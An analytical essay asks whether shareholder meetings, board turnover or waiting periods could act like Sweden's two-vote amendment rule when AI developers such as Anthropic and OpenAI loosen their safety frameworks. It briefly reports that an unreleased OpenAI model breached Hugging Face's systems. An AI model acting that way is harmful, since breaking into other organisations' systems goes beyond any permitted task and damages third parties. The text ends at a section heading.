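# What could stand in for an intervening election when an AI developer loosens its safety policy

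## What an election between two votes does, and who approves safety policy changes today

A written constitution is usually harder to change than an ordinary law. Some countries require a larger majority, and others hold a referendum. Others, including Sweden, require parliament to pass the same amendment twice with a general election in between, so the members who first voted for the change cannot complete it by themselves.

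The large AI developers now publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test their models for severe risks and what safeguards they apply. These work a little like constitutions for one subject. The company that wrote a framework can also rewrite it, and sometimes the new text promises less. A company holds no general election that could separate two votes on such a change. It does hold shareholder meetings, replace directors and committee members, receive outside reviews and train new models. A drafter could place any of these events between a first approval and a confirming vote. Some might change who decides, while others would only delay the second vote. Telling them apart requires a clear idea of what the election contributes when a constitution is amended.

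### Sweden's rule and two variants

Sweden has four fundamental laws. The main one, *The Instrument of Government* (2024, English edition), opens with the principle that all public power proceeds from the people, and the rule for amending the four laws fits that principle. The Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, must pass an amendment twice in identical words, with a general election in between, and the second vote can take place only after the newly elected Riksdag has convened. Each vote needs only an ordinary majority. Normally, at least nine months must pass between the proposal first reaching the chamber and the election, but the Riksdag's constitutional committee can grant an exception if five-sixths of its members agree.

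The nine months run up to the election, not between the two votes, so the first vote could come a few weeks before polling day and the second soon after the new members take their seats. During those months the proposal is public, and voters and parties can respond to it. The second vote must be on identical words, so the new Riksdag can accept or reject the text but cannot change it into something the voters never saw. Since 1980, a third of the members have also been able to force a referendum on the pending text, held at the same time as the election. Voters can reject the amendment in that referendum but cannot enact it, because a text that survives still needs the second vote.

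In Belgium and Iceland, a proposal to change the constitution triggers an election. Parliament dissolves once the Belgian parliament declares certain articles open to revision or the Icelandic parliament passes an amendment, so members who want the change have to risk their seats to get it.

Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that changes the pay of senators and representatives takes effect only after the next election of representatives. The amendment requires no second vote or other action by the new Congress.

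### What the election contributes

The simplest thing an intervening election adds is time. Between the two votes, opponents can organise, lawyers can find mistakes in the draft, and any crisis that prompted the proposal may pass. A rule that made the same parliament wait nine months and vote again would provide the same delay without an election.

An election also replaces some of the members who vote on an amendment, though many stand again and win. An amendment that every large party supports will have a majority both before and after the election. Replacing members matters when the first majority was narrow or depended on people who then lose their seats.

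Who picks the replacements is a separate matter. The selector is the person or body that chooses those who cast the second vote. In Sweden the selector is the electorate, which is outside the Riksdag and which the Riksdag does not appoint. If the Riksdag filled its own vacancies, it would have many new members after a few years, but most of them would probably think like the members who chose them. Control of the decision would stay with the same group despite the turnover.

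Voters also have the proposal in front of them when they choose, which is why the nine months are counted backwards from polling day. They could not use the election to oppose an amendment tabled after it. People mostly vote on taxes and hospitals, and few will switch parties over a constitutional clause, so the election gives them a chance to object but falls well short of a verdict on the amendment. That chance still has some effect, because a party that backs an unpopular amendment has to defend it during the campaign. Belgian voters get a weaker version of this chance, because the declaration names the articles open to revision but leaves the new wording to the parliament they are about to elect.

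Finally, an intervening election affects the first vote, because members do not know whether they will still be in office when the change takes effect. A majority that bends the rules in favour of whoever governs may end up helping its opponents. The Twenty-seventh Amendment depends mainly on this uncertainty. A representative who votes for a pay rise is voting for a rise in the next House, where someone else may hold the seat. The uncertainty is weaker for senators, who serve six years. Only about a third of them face the voters at each election, so most senators who vote for a rise will still be there to collect it.

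New members can have more or less influence after an intervening election, depending partly on what happens if they do nothing. The American procedure for pay laws has the delay, the new members, the outside selector, the public proposal and at least some of the uncertainty, but its new members have less influence than Sweden's. A Swedish amendment fails if the new majority does nothing, whereas an American pay law takes effect unless the new Congress passes another law to stop it, which the president can veto.

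### What a developer can loosen

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic describes the policy as a voluntary framework. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework*, illustrates what such policies contain. Under it, OpenAI tests its major models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the level OpenAI calls High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

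California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both now call for a written framework, which OpenAI provides in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A separate document, the Preparedness Framework, sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Those extra promises are the easiest for OpenAI to reverse, because it made them voluntarily and largely sets the terms for withdrawing them.

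A loosening is a change to a safety framework that removes, weakens or makes optional something the developer had committed to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, includes a small loosening. Anthropic had committed to share its periodic Risk Reports, which cover the dangers its models pose, in full and unredacted with all staff who have regular clearance. It now commits to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted copies with the rest of the regular-clearance staff. Anthropic's reason is that some of the material is highly sensitive and the company is growing. That may well be a good reason, but the change is still a loosening, because the term applies whether or not a change is justified. GovAI, writing about Anthropic's much larger rewrite of February 2026, thought it better on balance for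 a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

Other changes are harder to classify. The July version also revises the threshold at which Anthropic would treat its models as having automated AI research. It now specifies that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress constant. No safeguard changed, but if the earlier wording covered this case, the trigger for several safeguards became harder to reach. Anthropic presents the revision as clarifying what it had always meant. Someone has to decide whether that is right before anyone can know whether a rule on loosenings applies.

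A developer can reduce some safety efforts without changing its framework. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, on conditions that include a public acknowledgement and staying more protective than the rival. Using that exception complies with the existing framework, although adding it to a framework that lacked it would be a loosening. Anthropic keeps many of its concrete plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public but "not hard commitments". It commits to trying not to weaken those goals merely because it has failed to reach them, but the approval rule for changes to the RSP does not clearly cover the Roadmap.

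Revisions also come quickly. Five versions of Anthropic's RSP took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One of them gave new powers over outside review to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company (Anthropic, 2026, version history). Requiring an election-like event before every revision would have delayed that improvement, which is a reason to apply the requirement only to loosenings.

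### Who approves a change now

The table shows the approval rules at Anthropic and OpenAI. It omits Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which also publish frameworks, because who must approve changes to those frameworks is unconfirmed.

| Text | Who proposes | Who approves | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, in consultation with the LTBT | Effect of an objection from the LTBT; any wait before the change takes effect |
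| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No one in particular | Chief executive or a designee, on a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse | Whether the board must see the change beforehand |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Safety Advisory Group, five named officers or executive leadership | No approver | Who takes the final decision |

None of these texts requires a second vote, a waiting period or a stricter procedure for loosening a policy, so a developer can do so with one decision on one day.

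At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board then decides "in consultation with" the LTBT. The 2023 rule was similar and required board approval after consulting the LTBT. The present wording does not specify the order in which the two bodies consider a change.

The LTBT has more influence than a consulted body normally would, because it elects and removes a majority of the directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports from Anthropic's prospectus. But it has no vote on changes to the RSP. The RSP does require the LTBT to approve the choice of outside reviewers. It also requires both the LTBT and the board to approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. These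 requirements are a working model of LTBT approval, which Anthropic has so far not extended to changes in the RSP.

Anthropic must publish a new version of its safety policy on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first learn of a loosening on that day. Under the Swedish arrangement, by contrast, the proposal is public for nine months before anyone outside parliament has to act on it.

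OpenAI's rule puts the decision lower down, with the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, first reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. It can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's phrase has no ability to "filibuster". A chief executive who wants to loosen the framework could thus propose the change, select the panel that advises on it and approve it.

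The check comes from the board. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. This resembles the American pay rule more than the Swedish rule because the change stands if the directors do nothing.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the link it gave for the framework still led to the April 2025 update. Under the April 2025 rule, the chief executive decides on a rewrite and the board must not object. Whether the new text loosens anything can't be judged until it can be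 compared with the current one.

The "Update and approval process" section of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't name an approver. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. Material updates go "for oversight" to the board of OpenAI Ireland and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the head of the group. OpenAI publishes the changes and its justification within 30 days of the update, by which time the new text may already apply. The chief executive may approve these updates too, since OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more on how it governs deployments, but approving a model's release is a different decision from approving a change to the release rules. Anyone who wants to add a second vote to this document would first have to establish who approves changes now.

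## Five questions that show whether an event changes the deciders

Once a developer has settled who approves changes to its safety framework, it can add a second vote without much trouble. Choosing the intervening event, meaning whatever must happen between the first approval of a loosening and the second vote, is harder. Almost any event will delay a loosening. A drafter who wants to know whether it will also change who decides can ask:

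1. How many of those casting the second vote did not cast the first?
2. Who selected the newcomers, and does the proposer influence that selector?
3. Was the proposed loosening public when the selector chose them?
4. Can the proposer cause the event, hasten it or define what counts as one?
5. Does a no kill the change, and does silence?

The proposer is whoever proposes the loosening, usually the chief executive and senior management. A Swedish election scores well on nearly all of these questions, but a company event will often score well on some and badly on others. Simple arithmetic helps show how much each answer matters.

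### How many seats have to change hands

Take a body of n members in which a motion needs m yes votes, and suppose y members voted yes the first time. The second vote fails only if the yes votes fall to m − 1 or fewer. If everyone who stays votes as before, the number of seats that must pass from supporters to opponents is at least

y − m + 1.

On a seven-member board, four votes make a majority. Reversing a 5–2 decision requires two supporters' seats to pass to opponents, and reversing a 7–0 decision requires four. So an event that is a real check on a divided board may be almost no check on a united one.

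The formula assumes that the original opponents stay. Each opponent who leaves raises the number of newcomers who must vote no by one, because one of those votes only replaces the opponent's. Suppose two supporters and one opponent leave after a 5–2 vote. All three newcomers then have to oppose the change, so they are a weaker check than two newcomers who had both replaced supporters. A drafter therefore needs to know whom the new directors replaced as well as how many there are.

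If a different body, such as a shareholder meeting or an external reviewer, holds the second vote, the result depends on whether that body approves, not on the first tally.

### How likely a newcomer is to object

A newcomer who takes a supporter's seat may also support the change. Let q be the chance that a newcomer opposes it, and assume for now that newcomers decide independently. If q is 0.5, replacing two supporters after a 5–2 vote blocks the change only when both newcomers oppose it, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Replacing four supporters after a 7–0 vote blocks it 6.25% of the time. The table gives the chance of blocking the change for other values of q and for larger turnovers.

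| First vote on a board of seven | Supporters replaced | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–2 | 2 | 1% | 25% | 64% |
| 5–2 | 5 | 8% | 81% | 99% |
| 7–0 | 4 | 0.01% | 6.25% | 41% |
| 7–0 | 7 | 0.3% | 50% | 97% |

After a 5–2 vote, two newcomers who each have an even chance of objecting are more likely to block the change than five newcomers who each have a one-in-ten chance. If each newcomer's chance of objecting is close to zero, even a completely new board would almost always confirm the loosening.

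A proposer who picks the newcomers can keep q close to zero without asking for promises, by choosing people who see the business the same way. Gratitude may also play a part. China requires its listed companies to disclose dissent by directors, which lets researchers see disagreements that stay private in most countries. In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, a study of those companies, independent directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, and also in the 60 days before a chair's departure. That looks like an exchange of favours that ends when one side leaves. This is only an association, and a chair's exit may coincide with troubles that would provoke dissent anyway. Still, it seems to have mattered who had appointed these directors and whether that person was around, even though the directors were formally independent.

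Publicity also affects q, because a selector outside the company can look for sceptical candidates only if it knows that a loosening is coming. Secrecy favours the proposer, who can still recommend candidates likely to support the plan. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would probably hear of a loosening before the public did, because the board has to consult it. Ordinary shareholders voting on directors would not know unless the company published the proposal before the meeting.

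### Where the arithmetic is too simple

Returning members can change their minds. If each of the five supporters in a 5–2 vote has a 10% chance of switching, and the two opponents hold firm, an unchanged board blocks the loosening 8% of the time. A board that replaced all five supporters with newcomers whose q was 0.1 would block it just as often. So turnover helps only to the extent that q is higher than the chance that the departing member would have reconsidered.

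Newcomers may also defer to colleagues who know the company better and have already voted for the change. This lowers q even when an outsider chose the newcomers, and the effect is probably strongest in their first months.

Assuming that newcomers vote independently can also understate how strong a check they provide. People chosen by one selector for similar reasons tend to vote alike. Four newcomers who each had an even chance of opposing a change that had passed 7–0 would block it 50% of the time if they always voted together, but 6.25% of the time if they decided separately. An outside selector who appoints several like-minded people at once can therefore be a much stronger check than the table suggests.

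Boards can also change size. Suppose a board approved a policy change 5–2 but would now reject it 4–3 because opponents have replaced two supporters. If the company adds two seats and fills them with allies, the change passes 5–4. Four of the nine members are new since the first vote, which looks like a thorough change of deciders, but the outcome is the same.

### Control of the event and the meaning of silence

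A proposer's power to cause the event is sometimes harmless. The Belgian parliament, for example, can trigger an election but cannot choose who wins. The power does more damage when the proposer also influences the selector or can pick a favourable moment. A chief executive who knows that two sceptical directors will leave in the spring can wait until they have gone to propose a loosening. A proposer that defines the event has similar freedom. If a rule requires a "new model" between the votes and the company decides what counts as one, the company can satisfy the rule more or less when it likes.

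The effect of an abstention depends on how the rule counts votes. Suppose two supporters leave after a 5–2 vote and their successors abstain, so the second vote is three in favour and two against. The change passes if it needs a majority of the votes cast but fails if it needs four of the seven seats. Under the second rule, newcomers who are unsure can block the change by abstaining.

Under a rule like OpenAI's, a change stands unless the board reverses it, so inaction favours the proposer. On that divided board of seven, the two opponents would need two more votes for a reversal, and someone would first have to call the vote. A 4–4 split on a board of eight would defeat a loosening that needs confirmation but not one that stands unless reversed.

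### What delay alone can do

An event that brings in no newcomers still delays the change, and there is a serious argument that delay alone improves decisions. Vermeule's *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001) examines rules that restrain self-interested officials by making them unsure who will gain from a decision. A market regulator whose savings are in a blind trust, for example, cannot favour her own shares because she doesn't know what they are. Vermeule distinguishes these rules from ones that replace the decider. For example, when the US Senate tries a president, the Chief Justice presides instead of the vice president, who would become president after a conviction.

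Delaying when a decision takes effect is one way to create this uncertainty. Officials usually know what will benefit them over the next few months but know much less about later years, which are the only years a delayed law can affect. The Twenty-seventh Amendment does this for congressional pay, and the Emoluments Clause of the US Constitution does something similar for jobs. Members of Congress may not take a federal office during their current term if Congress created it or raised its pay in that term. A president can still promise the job for later, but by then the member may have lost an election, the president may have left office, or a new Senate may refuse to confirm the appointment.

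The argument depends on the deciders not knowing whether they will be among the winners. Fagan and Levmore, in *Legislative sunrises*, give the example of an agreement to create federal judgeships that the winner of the next presidential election will fill. Either party might get to fill them. An AI developer's directors are rarely in that position. A looser framework makes releasing models easier or cheaper, and directors who own shares can expect to gain from that next year as well as this year. They also keep their shares if they leave the board, whereas a defeated representative loses the salary. With a delay, they may be unsure how much they will gain, but they can be fairly confident of gaining something.

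Deciders who have no stake do not need to be uncertain about whether they will benefit. In Vermeule's terms, a ban on financial interests works by making deciders certain that they will not benefit. Anthropic's trustees are in that position, although the directors they elect may not be.

Delay is more effective against a loosening designed for one particular model. If the new rule cannot apply until after the planned release, the company has to meet the old requirements or hold the model back, and much of the reason for the change disappears. *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (Gersen and Posner, 2007) argues that the timing of a law affects who benefits from it and who bears its burdens, and that rules on timing can reduce conflicts of interest between legislators and the public and correct flaws in how a legislature deliberates. Such rules could help with both problems when a company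 loosens its policy in the week before a launch.

The waiting period has to be compulsory, because companies are unlikely to choose a delay when it would matter most. Fagan and Khan, who study the timing of legal rules, summarise a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues in which lawmakers postpone a rule when, among other things, its immediate benefits are small. A developer that behaved the same way would delay a loosening it had no immediate use for, but rush one that a finished model depended on.

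Vermeule also warns that officials who cannot expect to benefit from a decision may lose the motivation to make it, so rules of this kind reduce useful activity as well as self-dealing. For a developer, that loss of motivation is tolerable when the decision would weaken its own commitments but harmful when it would strengthen them, which is another reason to apply any waiting period only to loosenings.

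A more troubling objection is that delay can make a bad change easier to approve. *Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet* (Herz-Roiphe and Grewal, 2015) studies constitutional amendments that take effect only after a long wait. Fagan (2016), in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, summarises their argument that lawmakers who would reject a difficult reform today may accept it if it starts later. Herz-Roiphe and Grewal see promise in this because the delay makes legislators less selfish. They also warn that a generation that legislates only for its successors escapes the usual democratic accountability. They would therefore limit the technique to reforms that make later generations better able to govern themselves.

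A loosening with a distant start date could escape accountability in the same way. Directors near the end of their terms could approve it, avoid an argument with management and leave their successors to deal with the consequences. If the change took effect automatically, the delay would be worse than no delay. Requiring the successors to vote for the change removes most of this problem, because they can refuse it.

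A second vote also delays the decision, which has a different effect from delaying the date it applies. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, models a committee of two factions that must both agree to a project, although only one will benefit. His example is a railway through two regions, one of which will later get a factory. If the railway costs each region 0.4 and the factory is worth 1, a region supports the railway only while its chance of getting the factory is at least 40%, so both support it only while the chances lie between 40% and 60%. Once the firm announces the factory's location, the losing region blocks the railway permanently. Delaying the vote gradually removes the uncertainty that made agreement possible.

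Voters in a second vote on a loosening would know things that the first voters had to guess, such as which model the change would help and how that model had performed in safety tests. This knowledge can stop the change only if those who object have enough votes. Ginzburg's result depends on each faction being able to block the project. If the same company directors stand to gain from the change at both votes and hold the board majority each time, they will have learned more about a change they already wanted, and they can confirm it.

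## Waiting for a shareholder meeting

If the same directors can confirm a change they already wanted, a drafter might turn to shareholders, who elect the directors and are the closest thing a company has to voters. A listed US company normally holds a shareholder meeting every year. A rule could require the board to vote on the loosening both before and after that meeting, or to ask shareholders to ratify it.

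### What shareholders can decide

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and many other large US companies, puts directors in charge of the company and gives shareholders a few powers. Shareholders elect directors at the annual meeting. They also vote on amendments to the charter, the company's founding document, but the board must first propose the amendment. Passing it takes a majority of all outstanding votes, so unvoted shares count against it. Shareholders can change the bylaws, which rank below the charter, without the board. But a bylaw ordering directors to keep a particular safety rule might not survive in court, because it would take over a decision the law gives to directors. The board can call a special meeting between annual ones, and some companies let large shareholders call one too.

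The board or management normally adopts a safety framework, so shareholders have no vote on it unless the company gives them one. A shareholder who objects to a loosened framework can submit a proposal to the next annual meeting. Nearly all such proposals are requests, and the board can lawfully ignore a request even if it wins a majority.

The proposal may not reach the ballot, because federal rules let a company exclude certain kinds. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, used to tell companies whether they agreed with an exclusion, but the SEC stopped reviewing these requests for the 2026 season. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025. The staff agreed on five, sponsors withdrew three and four went to a vote.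 In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. If a rule relied on shareholders to put a loosened safety policy to a vote, the company would therefore have some control over whether they could.

### A meeting that falls between two board votes

If the board approves a loosening before the annual meeting and confirms it afterwards, shareholders contribute only by electing the directors who cast the second vote. The timetable gives them little chance to use that power.

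Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that the company sent out the documents for its annual meeting on 16 April and met on 27 May. Its board could have approved a loosening on 15 April and confirmed it on 28 May, after a wait of six weeks. Only people who owned shares on 1 April could vote, so an investor who bought shares to oppose the change would have been too late. Companies also set a deadline for nominating rival directors, usually three or four months before the meeting. If a loosening became public in April, that deadline would have passed, so opponents could withhold their votes from the existing directors but could not nominate anyone else. A drafter who wants the election to matter would have to count back from the nomination deadline, much as Sweden counts back nine months from polling day.

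Even with more notice, few seats would change hands. Meta's board nominated only sitting directors in 2026, and all twelve won. Meta's shareholders can vote for a candidate or withhold their vote, and an unopposed candidate needs only one vote in favour. Many other large companies require a majority, but well over 99% of unopposed directors at large US companies get one in a typical year. Reversing even a 5–2 board vote would mean replacing two of the directors who supported it, and shareholders at an ordinary annual meeting replace nobody against the board's wishes.

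John Elkann's result at Meta shows how little a protest vote can do. He kept his board seat with 82.7% of the vote. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's recalculation without the shares of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, puts Elkann's support among everyone else at 44.6%.

### A meeting that ratifies the loosening

Asking the shareholders to cast the second vote is a much bigger change, at least on paper. A different body decides, it sees the text before it votes, and the rule can provide that a no vote blocks the policy change. A US company that asks for shareholders' votes must also send them a document explaining the proposal, and it can face legal action if that document is misleading. Lawyers scrutinize a press release about the same change much less.

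The counting rule still matters. About 213 million of the votes represented at Meta's meeting were "broker non-votes", which arise when an investor holds shares through a broker and gives no voting instructions. Brokers can vote such shares on routine business, such as approving the auditor, but not on most other items. Like abstentions on a board, broker non-votes have no effect if ratification needs a majority of the votes cast, but they have the same effect as votes against the loosening if it needs a majority of all the votes that exist. The same is true of shares whose owners ignore the meeting.

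Neither count matters if one person can supply the majority alone.

### Where one group already has the votes

In a controlled company, one shareholder or group has enough votes to elect most of the directors. Several of the main AI developers are controlled companies or belong to one.

| Developer | Who controls shareholder votes | Share of general votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The seven co-founders jointly | 50.1% |
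| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% |
| Alphabet, owner of Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.9% |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk | More than 82% |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors | Not comparable |

The Meta and Alphabet figures come from Glass Lewis and are for the companies' 2026 meetings. Each founder group owns less than a fifth of its company's economic value, but its special shares carry ten votes each.

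SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and more than 82% afterwards, according to the amended prospectus as reported in JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026). His ten-vote Class B shares also elect a majority of the board as a separate class. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) therefore warns investors that he can control the outcome of anything that needs shareholder approval.

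Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit Foundation appoints the directors of the operating company, so investors would not elect them at a shareholder meeting. A ratifying vote weighted by ownership would be less one-sided, because the Foundation then held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. But Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own customers, so it has a direct interest in the models being released.

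Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Under the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, a company owned by the seven co-founders gets a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Libnanews explains in its account of the final prospectus that this percentage is fixed, so issuing more Class A shares does not dilute it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

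Anthropic's seven co-founders would normally decide a shareholder vote, because they control the Class F share by majority, with one vote each. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would need the votes of three of the other six to ratify a loosening he had proposed. One of the six is his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and chair. The public could decide the result only if no majority of the co-founders agreed, because the Class F share would then generally follow the split among Class A votes. The co-founders would still have a say in that count, since they also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, according to figures Financial Express took from the amended prospectus.

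The co-founders' share also decides the election of every director the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose. The Trust picks four of the seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Reversing a loosening that the board had approved unanimously would take four votes, so public shareholders could not do it even if they could fill all three remaining seats.

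The Class F share can expire. The process starts after 90 days with fewer than three co-founders still at Anthropic, and Libnanews describes another 450 days before the company buys the share back. Class A holders would then control general votes, so a ratification would be a real test of outside opinion. Elections would change less, since KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would by then have split into three groups serving three-year terms. If the present numbers last, public shareholders might fill only about one seat a year, so an annual meeting between two board votes would be an even weaker check than at a company that elects its whole board every year.

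Companies are still adopting this kind of control. According to Lichtenberg, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. A drafter should check who holds the votes before wording a ratification clause.

### How the other shareholders vote on AI

A rule could leave out the controlling holder's votes and ask only the other shareholders to ratify the change, as companies sometimes do for deals in which the controller has a conflict of interest. The nearest evidence of how they would vote is the results on past AI proposals at shareholder meetings, but those proposals mostly asked for reports, so the outcome of a vote on a safety framework is uncertain.

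Glass Lewis calculates that AI-related proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won average support of 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The average excludes Microsoft. The most popular of these proposals in 2026 asked Amazon to report on how data centres and AI would affect its climate targets. It won 18.4%, down from 20.1% for the same proposal a year earlier. Proposals about who should oversee AI won much less support. One asking Alphabet to make its audit committee officially responsible for AI oversight won 3.7%. Glass Lewis takes this to mean that investors will not overrule a board unless the sponsor has found a clear problem and a sensible solution. The fall in the average may also partly reflect a change in the mix of proposals.

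Controlling votes lower the recorded support for proposals at Meta and Alphabet. On the proposal for a report on how Meta oversees its use of data for AI, Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes were 69% of the votes cast for and against, so the proposal would have reached 31% if every other voter had supported it. The table shows support in 2026 with and without the controlling votes.

| Proposal | Reported support | Without controlling votes |
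|---|---|---|
| Meta: report on AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet: report on AI data use | 12.3% | About 30–38% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.2% | About 96% |

The adjusted Meta figures are from *Meta AGM Results*, which assumes that Zuckerberg voted against each proposal. For Alphabet, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates the 96% by leaving out all the ten-vote Class B shares, which roughly triples the reported result. The same ratio puts support for the AI data proposal at about 38%. Leaving out only the shares of Page and Brin, who do not own all the Class B stock, puts it at about 30%. Before adjustment, support was almost the same in 2025, at 9.9% for the Meta proposal and 12.4% for Alphabet's.

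The AI proposals failed among outside shareholders too, by roughly two to one at best. At the same meetings, those shareholders opposed management on matters affecting their own power and money. They backed equal voting rights by huge margins, and most of Alphabet's unaffiliated votes went against its pay programme.

No Amazon shareholder can outvote all the others, yet the company's best-supported AI proposal still lost by more than four to one. Management would probably win a ratification vote even more easily, because it would be recommending a yes. This evidence suggests that a typical outside shareholder's chance of opposing a looser safety policy is well under half, and with millions of votes, a majority leaning towards approval almost always wins. An unusually alarming change might get less support, particularly if it followed a serious accident.

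### Company law's own second meetings

The UK Companies Act 1862 required two votes for important changes, such as altering a company's internal rules. A special resolution had to pass at one general meeting and be confirmed at another, held at least fourteen days but no more than a month later.

Under that procedure, the same people could vote at both meetings, apart from a few who had bought or sold shares in between. The second vote was also easier to win, because it needed only a simple majority, while the first needed three-quarters of the votes. If 100 members attended both meetings and the motion passed 75–25 at the first, at least 25 supporters would have had to change their minds to defeat it at the second. Opponents' main chance was to bring in members who had missed the first meeting.

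The Companies Act 1929 required a single meeting for special resolutions, with at least 21 days' notice of the proposal. Parliament replaced the confirming meeting with longer notice, which suggests it saw the meeting's practical value as a warning to members. A letter could give that warning without assembling everyone twice. Similarly, if a second meeting of the same shareholders at an AI developer adds only time and publicity, a compulsory notice period would supply both with less effort.

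A Swedish cooperative still needs decisions at two consecutive general meetings to change its rules, unless every voting member agrees. In the housing cooperatives that own many Swedish apartment blocks, at least half of those voting must support the change at the first meeting and at least two-thirds at the second. If the same hundred people vote at both meetings, a proposal that passes 60–40 at the first will fail at the second unless at least seven more members support it. This check is stronger than the old British one because it requires a higher majority, and a single meeting with a two-thirds rule would have stopped the same proposal. Members of a housing cooperative also have to live with its rules, whereas most of the people a safety framework protects own no shares in the developer.

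### Whether shareholders should decide at all

A safety framework exists mainly to protect people outside the company, such as the potential victims of a biological attack that a model made easier. Shareholders profit from a faster or cheaper release, and if it goes badly they can lose no more than they invested. Victims may lose much more and have no vote. In Sweden, by contrast, the electorate is broadly the people who will live under the constitution. A shareholder meeting also gives the most votes to whoever owns the most shares, so an ordinary saver has almost no influence despite being as exposed to the danger as a billionaire.

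Defenders of shareholder votes reply that large investors own a little of nearly everything. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money if an AI disaster damaged the whole economy, so it should care about harms that a developer's founder could ignore. The difference in incentives can be large. Suppose a loosening would add 1% to the developer's value, and the founder's entire fortune is in the company. If a catastrophe would wipe out that fortune, the founder still gains money on average as long as the loosening adds less than a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe.

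Now take a fund with 1% of its portfolio in the developer. The loosening raises the portfolio's value by only 0.01%. If the catastrophe would cost the fund 20% of everything it owns, the bet stops paying once the added risk exceeds

0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000. On these invented numbers the fund will tolerate only a twentieth of the risk that the founder will. It may be more cautious still if it also owns the developer's rivals, since some of the gain would then come out of its other holdings.

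This is a good reason to prefer diversified investors to founders as judges of a looser safety policy. But the fund in the example would still approve a change that added a 1-in-5,000 chance of catastrophe. The fund counts deaths only so far as they lower the value of its investments, so an epidemic that killed a hundred thousand people in a poor country might barely affect its decision. The people who vote the fund's shares also have less incentive than its savers to prevent a disaster. A manager whose performance is measured against other funds gains little by preventing a disaster that would hurt them all equally.

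The votes at Meta and Alphabet so far give little support to the idea that diversified investors would resist a dangerous loosening of safety policy. Large diversified funds own a substantial part of both companies' outside shares, yet most outside votes went against the AI proposals. Those proposals concerned data, chatbots and oversight more than catastrophes, so the votes are not a direct test, but they make it hard to assume that such investors would resist.

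A company can also issue shares that carry votes but no economic rights. Anthropic's Class E shares, which go to employees other than the co-founders, are one example, with votes on certain limited matters. Nothing suggests that those matters include the safety framework, and many employees also own ordinary shares, so they could gain from a loosening. Still, a developer could issue a similar share to a body with no financial stake and let it vote only on proposals to loosen the safety policy. The shareholders' meeting would then mainly be where that body voted.

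## When the board has changed

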